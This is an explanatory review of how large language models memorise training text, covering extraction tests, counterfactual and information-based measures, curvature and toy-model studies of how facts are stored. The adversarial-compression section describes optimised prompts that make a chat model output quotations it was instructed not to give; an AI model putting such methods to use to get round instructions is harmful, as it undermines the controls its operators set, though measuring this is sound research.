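# Memorisation in large language models, representation geometry and the stability of features

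## What memorisation is, how it is measured, and what stability means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Most of what the model learns is general, such as grammar, idiom and the usual layout of a contract or computer program. Some is specific to individual training texts, and researchers call storing this content memorisation. It matters to copyright holders and to people whose personal details are in the training data. Memorisation is also useful, because a model that stored no particulars would have to make them up.

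Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training passage token for token from its opening. For example, a model given the start of the MIT software licence, "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person", will typically continue with "obtaining a copy of this software" and go on word for word. Factual memorisation is the ability to recall a specific fact from training in many wordings, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. One wrong word makes a verbatim continuation incorrect, whereas a model can state a fact correctly without reproducing any sentence it saw in training. A small change to the weights might therefore damage the model's recall of the licence but not of the capital, or the reverse. Whether either kind of memorisation reacts to such changes differently from general ability is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how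 one measures it.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers, called its embedding. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network) processes each token position separately. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

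The distances, angles and dimensionality of embeddings and hidden states make up a model's representation geometry. A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that represents one property of the input, such as "this is legal prose". Models appear to hold more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, three features in a plane can be spaced at most 120 degrees apart, so measuring any one also picks up some of the other two. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network used to separate such overlapping features. It learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

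### Measures of memorisation

The standard test of verbatim memorisation comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string is extractable with k tokens of context, or k-extractable, if the model produces it exactly under greedy decoding when prompted with a k-token string that precedes it in the training data. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

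The choice of k matters a lot. Carlini and colleagues prompted a model of 6 billion parameters (weights) with passages from its own training data and asked for the next 50 tokens. The model completed 33% of the passages exactly when given 50 tokens of context, and 65% when given 450. A passage can therefore look unmemorised simply because the prompt was short. These shares do not describe the training data as a whole, because the researchers deliberately over-sampled repeated passages.

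Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, fixed both the prompt and the continuation at 32 tokens, and much later work has kept that choice. They studied Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and data order are public. They also gave partial credit, through a memorisation score:

score = (1/N) × (number of positions i at which Gᵢ = Sᵢ)

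Here S is the true continuation, G is the model's greedy continuation and N is their length. If the true text is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom.", seven of ten positions match and the score is 0.7. Tokens count only if they match at the same position. In another of their examples, the model inserts one extra word after the third token and scores 0.3, though nearly everything after it is correct but shifted by one place. Intermediate scores are uncommon in practice. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, scored passages for 20 models from six families and found most of them near the bottom of the scale, with a sharp spike at exactly 1.

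Greedy decoding also misses some memorised text. A memorised continuation can be very probable as a whole, but if another token is more probable at any one step, greedy decoding picks that token and the output diverges. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) illustrates this with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B fails to reproduce greedily. The alternative is to compute the probability of the whole continuation, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This takes about as much compute as the greedy test.

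Another way to measure memorisation is by compression. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, search for the shortest prompt of any kind, including gibberish, that makes the model output a target text. They divide the length of the target by the length of that prompt and count the text as memorised if the ratio exceeds 1. This measure can detect memorised text that ordinary prompting misses. When they instructed a chat model not to give famous quotations, ordinary prompting failed but a short optimised prompt still produced the quotation, so the instruction had hidden the text without removing it. Chen and colleagues use "compression ratio" differently, to mean the smallest share of the original context that still makes the model output the passage, so a lower ratio indicates stronger memorisation. For Pythia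 it is often 0.5 or less, which means that 16 of the 32 context tokens are enough.

None of these tests asks whether the model needed to see the passage at all. Counterfactual memorisation does. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training text x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

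where accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly given the true text before them. To estimate it they trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that every document had roughly 100 models that had seen it and 300 that had not. An old press report in capital letters scored 0.65. A templated notice about stock options, one of many near-copies, scored 0.04, because removing one copy leaves all the others. By the same logic the MIT licence would score close to zero, although it is about as extractable as text gets. The two measures come apart on exactly the most repeated passages, and a claim about "memorised text" can flip depending on which one a study used.

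### Memorisation in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) treat memorisation as an amount of information, measured in bits. Any model that assigns probabilities to text can also compress it, encoding a text of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. If a trained model encodes a passage in fewer bits than a reference model that captures only the general patterns of the language, they call the difference unintended memorisation.

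To measure how much a model can store, they trained small transformers on random tokens, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The total a model stored rose with the size of the dataset until it reached a plateau, which is the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters at 16-bit precision stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The average over all their models was 3.51, though the figure usually quoted is 3.6. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra bits in each weight did not add capacity.

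The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound for one architecture under one training recipe, though it is sometimes quoted as a universal constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the Morris procedure with a different family of small transformers and gets 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the main model stays frozen. It reports 2.00 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, again as a lower bound, since the largest dataset gave the highest reading. Across set-ups, the amount stored remains roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

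### Why repeating a predictable text proves little

If a model continues "181 182 183" with "184 185 186" and that series occurs in its training data, it passes the extraction test, even though it would have given the same continuation without having seen the series. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave their test prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number series, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

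Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn that sanity check into a formal test. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from after it, and prompted the model with 50 tokens from each. When they asked for only the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it had trained on. The false-positive rate, measured on passages it could not have memorised, was 1.84%. Good guessing would therefore be expected to account for about 24% of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token continuations the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match behind the second figure was text the model had already seen. False positives are much rarer with longer continuations, so results that rest on short matches deserve suspicion.

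The compression test has the same weakness. Cooper and colleagues found a prompt shorter than the target for a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

Researchers dispute how much of the existing evidence this objection undermines. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compare the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", for example, because that name is likely after many openings. On the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would label memorised failed this comparison.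 However, a phrase can be both common and stored. The ratio tests whether a continuation is tied to one particular opening, which is a narrower question than whether the model learned it from its training text. Morris and colleagues found that on large and carefully deduplicated training sets the extraction rate fell to the rate for unseen text, and they attributed all the remaining successful extractions to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that such studies overlook near-duplicates among the supposedly unseen passages, and that a failure under one procedure does not undermine a calibrated result under another.

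Their paper also distinguishes memorised passages from extractably memorised ones. A passage counts as memorised if its probability exceeds the level that comparable unseen text reaches. It counts as extractably memorised only if one could also produce it with a realistic number of queries. For Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets the first condition, but only 12.3% comes out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Damaging a model's weights could make a passage impractical to extract while its probability stays many orders of magnitude above chance. An experimenter who checks only for exact reproduction would then wrongly report that the passage had been erased.

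### Random insertion: the Hubble models

A model trained on ordinary data may memorise the MIT licence because the text is formulaic and therefore easy to learn, or because it appears so often. One cannot tell which from the finished model. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues address this problem by choosing the number of copies at random. They trained models in pairs, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of text. One model in each pair was trained on the plain corpus. The other was trained on the same corpus with book passages, invented biographies and test questions added, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before training, they deleted 7,540 documents that matched any of the added texts, so that the counts would be accurate.

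The number of copies of each passage was assigned at random, so the passages with 256 copies are on average no simpler than those with none, and any difference in how the model treats them is due to repetition. The passages with zero copies serve as the baseline for predictability. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, a passage from an obscure book that had appeared once had a lower loss (the model's average prediction error per token) than one that had not appeared 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This rose to 73% at 16 copies and 100% at 256 copies. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger corpus than in the smaller one, so a passage's frequency relative to the rest of the corpus matters as well as the number of copies.

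Wei and colleagues use "perturbed" to describe models trained on data with added text; they did not alter the weights after training. The 500 billion training tokens are also far fewer than the 15 trillion used to train a commercial model such as Llama 3, so the number of copies at which memorisation begins will not transfer directly to such models.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

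If nobody randomised a model's training, the next best method is to sort memorised passages by how the model probably came to memorise them. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) did this for every 32-extractable passage in the Pythia models.

- **Recitation** covers passages with more than five copies in the training data. Software licences, Bible verses and website boilerplate dominate, and one example is a blogger's tagline with 52 copies.
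- **Reconstruction** covers passages that follow a template, either repeating a phrase or counting upwards. The series from 181 to 202 is one of their examples.
- **Recollection** is what remains: up to five copies and no such template, such as an encyclopaedia entry on a small settlement that appears twice.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 1,416,014 passages (84%) were recited, 53,968 (3%) reconstructed and 210,314 (13%) recollected. Recollection made up only 4.5% in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, so memorisation of rare text grows fastest with model size. The cutoff at five copies has some support, because each further copy makes memorisation more likely below that number but has little effect above it.

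"Rare" here means rare in exactly that wording. Many recollected passages are legal or religious texts, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model has learned the small differences between versions of a text it saw often. One recollected verse from Luke has only four exact copies, but the model saw it more than four times if other wordings are included. Counting exact copies therefore makes the distinction between recited and recollected passages look sharper than it is.

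### Three kinds of perturbation

From here on, stability means how little a named quantity changes under a stated perturbation. The perturbation can be applied in three places.

Changing the prompt without changing the model tests whether memorised text can be accessed. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 had the first 799 digits of pi in its weights, but produced only the first 25 when prompted with "3.14159". It produced all 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

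Changing a model's activations disturbs the computation while it runs. Chen and colleagues, for instance, add random noise to the residual stream at the first layer, with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5 times the typical size of the activations there. Once the noise is removed, the model behaves as it did before.

A parameter perturbation is a change to the weights, where the model stores what it has memorised, so it affects how the model processes every input. Examples include rounding the weights to fewer digits, deleting some of them, adding noise to them and training the model further.

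The outcome measure needs as much care as the perturbation, because exact reproduction of 32 tokens is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a small change to the weights leaves each token of a passage with a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. Token accuracy has dropped by 2 points, but the chance of getting all 32 right is 0.98³², or 52%. Next to a 2-point drop on a test of general knowledge, this makes memorised text look extraordinarily fragile, even though the damage per token is the same. Passages can also fail the 32-token test when the weights haven't changed. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) rechecked passages from the published Pythia list and found that 10–20% failed. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between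 their hardware and software and those of the original study.

### How a small change to the weights affects the loss

The loss is a smoother quantity than exact reproduction, and for small changes to the weights there is a standard approximation:

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

θ is the list of all the weights, δ the change to them, and L(θ) the loss on some chosen text. The gradient g holds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and g·δ multiplies each slope by the change in its weight and adds up the results. H, the Hessian, is a square table of second derivatives. Its entries give how fast each slope changes as one moves each weight, and δᵀHδ is the sum of every entry multiplied by the changes in the two weights it refers to. This is the loss curvature along δ, scaled by the square of the step's length. Directions with high curvature are sharp and the others are flat.

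Suppose a model has two weights and two losses, one on general text and one on a single memorised passage. For general text, let g = (0, 0), as expected at the end of training, and let H be diagonal with entries 100 and 1. For the passage, let g = (0, 0.5) and let H be diagonal with entries 10 and 80. The slope for the passage can be nonzero because training flattens the average loss over all texts, not the loss on each text.

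| Change δ | Loss on general text | Loss on the passage |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | ½ × 100 × 0.01 = +0.5 | ½ × 10 × 0.01 = +0.05 |
| (0, 0.1) | ½ × 1 × 0.01 = +0.005 | 0.05 + ½ × 80 × 0.01 = +0.45 |
| (0, −0.1) | ½ × 1 × 0.01 = +0.005 | −0.05 + ½ × 80 × 0.01 = +0.35 |

All three changes have the same length. Moving the first weight mainly harms general ability, while moving the second mainly harms recall of the passage. The second change raises the loss on the passage by 0.45 per token (in natural-log units), which cuts the probability of a 32-token continuation by a factor of nearly two million. Reversing the step flips the sign of the slope term but not of the curvature term. Doubling the step doubles the slope term and quadruples the curvature term. With random noise, the slope term averages to zero, leaving half the noise variance times the sum of the diagonal of H. The approximation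 holds only for small steps, so it does not apply to deleting half the weights.

Sharpness also depends on which text is included in L. If the passage were one of 1,000, each with its own sensitive direction, its curvature of 80 would add only 0.08 to the average. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that memorised examples in real models are sharp individually but flat on average. H is too large to write out for billions of weights, so such work uses substitutes such as the Fisher information and its K-FAC approximation. Some papers use "curvature" in a different sense. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023), for example, measures how the loss bends as the input changes and the weights stay fixed.

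### Fragile or durable?

Two expectations about memorised content compete, and both are reasonable.

On one view, memorisation is fragile. Many training examples push the weights in the same direction to support general skills, whereas a rare passage depends on fine adjustments that serve no other text. Any disturbance should therefore damage those adjustments first. Chen and colleagues found some support for this view. When they added noise to a model's activations, its internal state recovered less well on memorised passages than on others. The result is only a hint about the weights, since the noise was not added to them.

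Memorised content might instead be durable because repetition has entrenched it. Each additional copy raises the probability of the correct token, and greedy decoding fails only when another token becomes more probable. The loss also flattens as the model approaches certainty. For a token with probability p, the curvature with respect to the model's raw score for that token is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. However, Eichin and colleagues find that the rest of the training data keeps overwriting recited passages, so repetition may restore the memory more than it makes it durable.

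The two expectations may each be right about different content. A licence with thousands of copies is the most likely to be durable, and an encyclopaedia entry that appeared twice is the most likely to be fragile. The fact about Canberra doesn't fit either argument well, because training repeats it constantly but in different sentences, so it can become entrenched without any one wording having to survive.

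## Small models trained on invented data

Researchers who invent the training data know how often each fact appears in it and whether the model could have inferred that fact. Small networks also have few enough weights to inspect, so researchers can see how the networks store facts. This matters for stability because whether facts fail together or one at a time should depend on whether they share weights.

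### Storing examples or storing features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) began *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, by asking how a network could store sequences it has memorised verbatim. It could reserve one neuron for each sequence, but that would waste neurons. Since no two of the sequences ever occur at once, they could instead share neurons in superposition without interfering.

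To see whether this happens, they trained a tiny network to copy its input through a bottleneck. Each input had 10,000 features, and each feature was zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical input had about ten active ones. They then scaled every input to length 1. The network computes

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the input, x′ is the reconstruction, and h is a hidden state of two numbers, small enough to plot on a page. W and b are the weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

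With few training examples, the hidden states of the T examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon with T corners, while the directions for individual features formed no visible pattern. With many examples, five of the features took the corners of a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. The same architecture had stored examples in one case and features in the other. To track the change, Henighan and colleagues computed how much of a dimension each example has to itself:

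Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1. Two examples at right angles score 1 each, and T examples on a polygon score 2/T each.

Between the two extremes the plots were messy, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Six months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) corrected part of this account and showed that the plots were messy because training runs had failed to find the best solution. With better-tuned runs, storing the training examples gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, though above roughly 1,000 the network stored them in clusters that shared features rather than one by one. The original networks had switched to general features at around 5,000 examples, so their solution fitted the training data less well than memorising would have. What a network stores therefore depends on how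 training went as well as on which solution fits best.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears alongside the original study, studied what determines the switching point. General features appeared once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training set, whether common or rare. Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not move the switching point. He also repeated one example in a set of 30,000. Two or three copies made no difference, but with five copies the example displaced a general feature from one corner of the pentagon. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn replicated some of the original results and found double descent in several variants of the set-up.

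### Two ways to store the same facts

The toy network copies its input, whereas recalling a fact means getting from one item to another. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. For example, suppose a model learns three facts about four countries in a row: A borders B, B borders C and C borders D. Given a country u, the model assigns a score f(u)[v] to each possible neighbour v.

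An associative memory is a lookup table:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v)

Φ(u) is the embedding of u. The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so all the information about borders is in the matrix W, which is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over the stored pairs. If A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, W is a four-by-four table with a 1 for every border and a 0 elsewhere.

A geometric memory has no such table:

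f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v)

The score is the dot product of the two embeddings, so the embeddings have to hold the facts. One number is enough for each of the four countries: 3 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C and −3 for D.

| Pair | Borders apart | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | (−1) × (−3) = 3 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 3 × (−1) = −3 |
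| B and D | 2 | 0 | 1 × (−3) = −3 |
| A and D | 3 | 0 | 3 × (−3) = −9 |

Both memories rank every country's true neighbours above the others. When scoring possible neighbours of A, the lookup table gives C and D the same score. The geometric scores fall from 3 to −3 to −9 as distance from A grows, although the training data included only direct borders.

One flaw in the geometric version is that A scores 9 with itself. A deeper network can fix this with a second coordinate that alternates along the row, say +1, −1, +1, −1. Subtracting six times the product of two items' second coordinates from their score lowers A's score with itself to 3 and raises its score with B to 9. But A now scores −3 with D and −9 with C, so the scores no longer follow distance. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this zigzagging, but still count it as geometric because a suitable probe can recover the distances from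 the embeddings.

Damage should also affect the two memories differently. In the example, if one entry of W is erased, the model loses one border in one direction. If B's embedding is moved from 1 to −2, then, leaving self-scores aside, A scores highest with C, B with D, and D with B. Changing that one number makes the model give wrong answers for three of the four countries. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that this interdependence will make it harder to edit or remove single facts.

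### How much a lookup table can hold

A lookup table with one dimension per country soon becomes impractical. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that with random embeddings, a d × d matrix W can store close to d² pairs, where d² is its number of parameters. Orthogonal embeddings allow only d pairs.

The reason is that errors partly cancel. Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. When the model scores a wrong answer, each of the N stored pairs adds an error of about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d, with random sign, so the N errors typically add up to about √N/d. The right answer scores about 1. With d = 400 and 10,000 stored pairs, the typical error is 100/400 = 0.25. The largest of thousands of errors is several times the typical one, so N has to stay below d² by a factor that grows with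 the logarithm of N. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the condition from Nichani and colleagues as d² much larger than N(log N)⁴. When Nichani and colleagues trained such matrices to 99% accuracy, the d² they needed grew only as N log N.

The result extends to MLP layers, and to a one-layer transformer that has to pick out a subject and a relation from among irrelevant tokens. A large enough set of either attention weights or MLP weights can hold the facts. This is consistent with Morris and colleagues' measurements, in which storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

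The proofs assume random embeddings that stay fixed during training. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) train the embeddings too. Each person's embedding then becomes a sum of vectors for that person's attributes, such as birthplace and occupation, and a small MLP picks out the requested one. The embedding dimension needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of people. The total number of parameters is about the same as with fixed embeddings, because the embedding table now stores the facts. To check the MLP's role, they froze it and supplied suitable embeddings for a new set of facts, which it retrieved without further training. Damage to the MLP would impair retrieval of birthplaces in general, while damage to one embedding would affect the facts about one person.

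### The path-star task

The two memories do equally well on the borders of four countries. Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for a task that only a geometric memory should be able to learn. They used a path-star graph, in which many separate paths run outwards from a central node. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on every edge of one such graph, in both directions, and on 75% of its paths. They then gave it the outermost node of an unseen path and asked for that path's first node after the centre.

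One graph had 5,000 paths of length 5, another had 10,000 paths of length 6 (about 50,000 nodes), and the third had 10,000 paths of length 10. A random guess is right once in 5,000 attempts on the first graph and once in 10,000 on the other two. On unseen paths, the transformer and Mamba, a sequence model without attention, were both far above chance on all three graphs, and the transformer reached as much as 100% accuracy.

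A lookup table should fail here. The network would have to work back from the outer end of a path to its start, looking up each previous node in turn. In the strictest version of the task, training gives feedback only on the final answer, not on the intermediate steps. The number of possible chains of lookups grows exponentially with path length. All the wrong chains are equally wrong, so gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, has no slope to follow. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, the network still failed after 50,000 passes through the data. With trainable embeddings, accuracy began to rise within a couple of thousand passes. They call the frozen result preliminary, because failure in one set-up does not prove that the task can't be learned.

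If all the nodes of a path lie close together in embedding space, the network can solve the task in one step, by choosing whichever first node is nearest to the given outer node. The embeddings had this structure. The end node of a path was closer to its own first node than to the first nodes of other paths, including on paths that the network had never seen whole.

On the large graphs, transformers succeeded only when the training data included edges in both directions, and one trained only on outward edges did poorly. Training on edges first and paths afterwards also worked, but accuracy peaked and then dropped sharply as training on the paths continued.

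### Explanations that do not work

The same arrangement of embeddings appeared in models trained on the edges alone, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the path-finding questions. Without those questions, it was weaker in transformers but still strong in Mamba.

Limited capacity does not explain the geometry either. Nichani and colleagues' capacity result implies that networks of this width have room for a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues confirmed on four tiny graphs that the same architectures could memorise every edge with frozen embeddings, which the simplest of the networks could do only by lookup. The geometry also persisted without weight decay or dropout, two common ways of discouraging complicated solutions.

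The geometry is also no easier to find than a lookup table. In a wide network with frozen embeddings, a lookup table formed in two training steps, while a geometry took 100 or more steps when the embeddings could change.

The last candidate is brevity, since training often favours compact solutions. But the two memories need similar amounts of information for sparse graphs. In the four-country example, a lookup table stores three borders and needs 2 bits to name the neighbour in each, for a total of 6 bits. The geometry stores four positions, each with four possible values, for a total of 8 bits. The estimate for the geometry is also larger on the path-star graph.

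Training settings can determine whether a network learns a geometry or a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues varied these settings on a ring of 15 nodes and measured a margin that is positive if the embeddings alone, with only a simple rescaling between them, still rank true neighbours first. With small starting embeddings and a learning rate of 0.01, the margin was 7.87. With starting embeddings 50 times larger and a learning rate of 0.0001, it was −0.75 and the network had stored the ring as a lookup table. With small starting embeddings, the low learning rate still produced a geometry, though a weaker one, so it was not enough on its own to cause the lookup table.

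### Where the geometry comes from

To find a partial explanation, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the middle of the network, leaving only the embeddings. The result resembles Node2Vec, an established method for placing the nodes of a graph in space. This reduced model cannot hold an ordinary lookup table, so it cannot explain why the full network learns a geometric arrangement instead of one, but it shows how facts about direct neighbours can produce a global arrangement.

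The embeddings end up along a few eigenvectors of the graph. An eigenvector is a pattern of one number per node that the graph's connection matrix only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues change slowly from neighbour to neighbour. For the row of four countries, the first non-constant pattern is 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65, close to a scaled-down version of the 3, 1, −1, −3 used above. Such patterns carry long-range information because they weaken least over many steps along the graph's connections. After ten steps, a pattern with eigenvalue 0.9 keeps 35% of its strength, and one with eigenvalue 0.3 keeps less than 0.001%.

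Training filters out the other patterns. Each step changes the table of embeddings V by

ΔV = ηCV, with C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate, A the table of connections, D the number of connections of each node and P the model's current predictions. D⁻¹A holds the correct probabilities, so C measures the error. At the start the eigenvalues of C are almost all negative, and every pattern in V shrinks, the fast-changing ones most quickly. With η = 0.1, a pattern whose eigenvalue is −0.2 keeps 67% of its size after 20 steps, while one at −3 keeps less than 0.1%. As the embeddings become more alike, the eigenvalues of C rise, and those of the slow patterns reach zero first. These patterns stop shrinking and remain.

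Earlier theories of Node2Vec relied on a narrow embedding or an explicit penalty to get this result. Noroozizadeh and colleagues got it with no penalty and 100 dimensions for graphs of around 15 nodes. Their argument is partly empirical, and they prove only parts of it, under simplifying assumptions. The arrangements are cleaner in Node2Vec than in transformers, so they conjecture that a transformer's memory mixes geometry and lookup.

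### Rules and exceptions in one network

Language has both rules and exceptions, unlike a graph of arbitrary edges, which contains no general rule to learn. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a case simple enough to solve with equations. Each training input is a random vector in d dimensions with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow a fixed linear rule, but a fraction ε of them, called the facts, are set by coin toss. The network has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the coin-toss labels from training.

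A linear classifier cannot do both well. A kernel method can, because it predicts a label from the similarity between a new input and every training input. In this setting many common kernels behave like

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is the overlap between two inputs, and μ₁ and μ⋆ set the weight of the two terms. Different random inputs overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d is 10,000, and squaring makes that 0.0001. An input's overlap with itself is 1. The squared term is therefore close to zero except at the training example itself, where it acts as a private slot for that example's label. The linear term carries the rule over to new inputs.

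The ratio of the two terms, which Farné and colleagues express as an angle, γ = arctan(μ₁/μ⋆), determines how the model divides its capacity. With 10% facts and the square loss, the best angle is about 46 degrees, where the two terms have nearly equal weight. There the model recalls every fact and, given two rule-following examples per dimension, makes 20.8% errors on the rule, while the lowest error any method could achieve is 20.1%. At larger angles, the model needs a penalty on large weights to reach the same rule error, and the penalty reduces the number of facts it recalls. The same pressure on the weights therefore improves the rule and damages facts, but it acts during training, so this result does not test the effect of changing a finished network.

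Farné and colleagues then used photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were the random labels given to 1,228 pictures of cars among the 6,144 training images. They froze each network's internal features and refitted only the final layer under different penalties. With random features, the setting that worked best on cats and dogs gave the wrong label for many of the cars. With the features learned by a four-layer network, the best setting for cats and dogs still gave the assigned label for every car. Farné and colleagues do not explain how training produces such features.

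### When memorising wears structure away

For *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) invented a language of 250 words in five categories of 50. A word from category M is always followed by one from N, and a word from P by one from Q. The fifth category is filler. Each of the 5,000 permitted pairs occurs only once in the dataset, and the researchers held back a fifth of the sentences from training, so a model has to learn the categories to do well on the pairs it hasn't seen.

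They also tested points in embedding space that don't correspond to any word. They chose 200 points on the line between the average embedding of the M words and that of the P words. For each point, they put it into a sentence in place of a word's embedding and recorded the probability the model gave to N words and to Q words as the next word.

| Layers and embedding dimensions | Training steps | When structure appeared | What happened later |
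|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 8 dimensions | 5,000 | by step 550 | stable to the end |
| 4 layers, 32 dimensions | 500,000 | by step 400 | faded but survived |
| 4 layers, 128 dimensions | 500,000 | by step 300 | weakened by step 76,000, then lost |

All three models came to predict N at points near the M average and Q at points near the P average, with predictions changing smoothly in between. In the largest model this pattern later broke down, and the model gave N words very little probability even at the exact centre of category M. It still favoured N for actual M words in held-out sentences, though less strongly than before. Wang and colleagues describe the global structure as destroyed, but in their appendix they describe the result across all three runs of the largest model more mildly, as a "weaker and more fragmented response". The smallest model trained for only a hundredth as long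 as the others, so its stability is weak evidence about the effect of size.

A second experiment measured memorisation in bits, using a language of 60 words and sentences of six words. Encoding a sentence takes 35.44 bits if every word is treated as equally likely, and 20.93 bits with a perfect model of the grammar. If a model encodes training sentences in fewer than 20.93 bits, it must have stored some information about which sentences were in the training set. Early in training, the number of bits fell together for seen and unseen sentences. Later, the smallest model stayed near 20.93 bits. In the two larger models, seen sentences came to need fewer bits and unseen sentences more, and both changes were greatest in the largest model.

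Memorising could reduce the training loss by at most only one bit per sentence on average, because the training set contained half of all the grammatical sentences. The loss on unseen sentences could increase without limit, because a model can make them arbitrarily improbable without raising its training loss.

### Does memorising build geometry or destroy it?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues find that memorising creates a global arrangement of the embeddings, but Wang and colleagues find that it ruins one. Length of training does not explain the difference, since the larger models in the first grammar experiment went through their data 4,000 times and the path-star networks went through theirs up to 50,000 times.

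The material to be memorised differs more. Each edge of a path-star graph is arbitrary, but together the edges form a shape, and a model can store them by placing the nodes according to that shape. In the invented language, the shape comes from the rule that N follows M. The model must still memorise which of the permitted pairs were in the training set, and an arrangement by category cannot record this because the pairs were selected at random.

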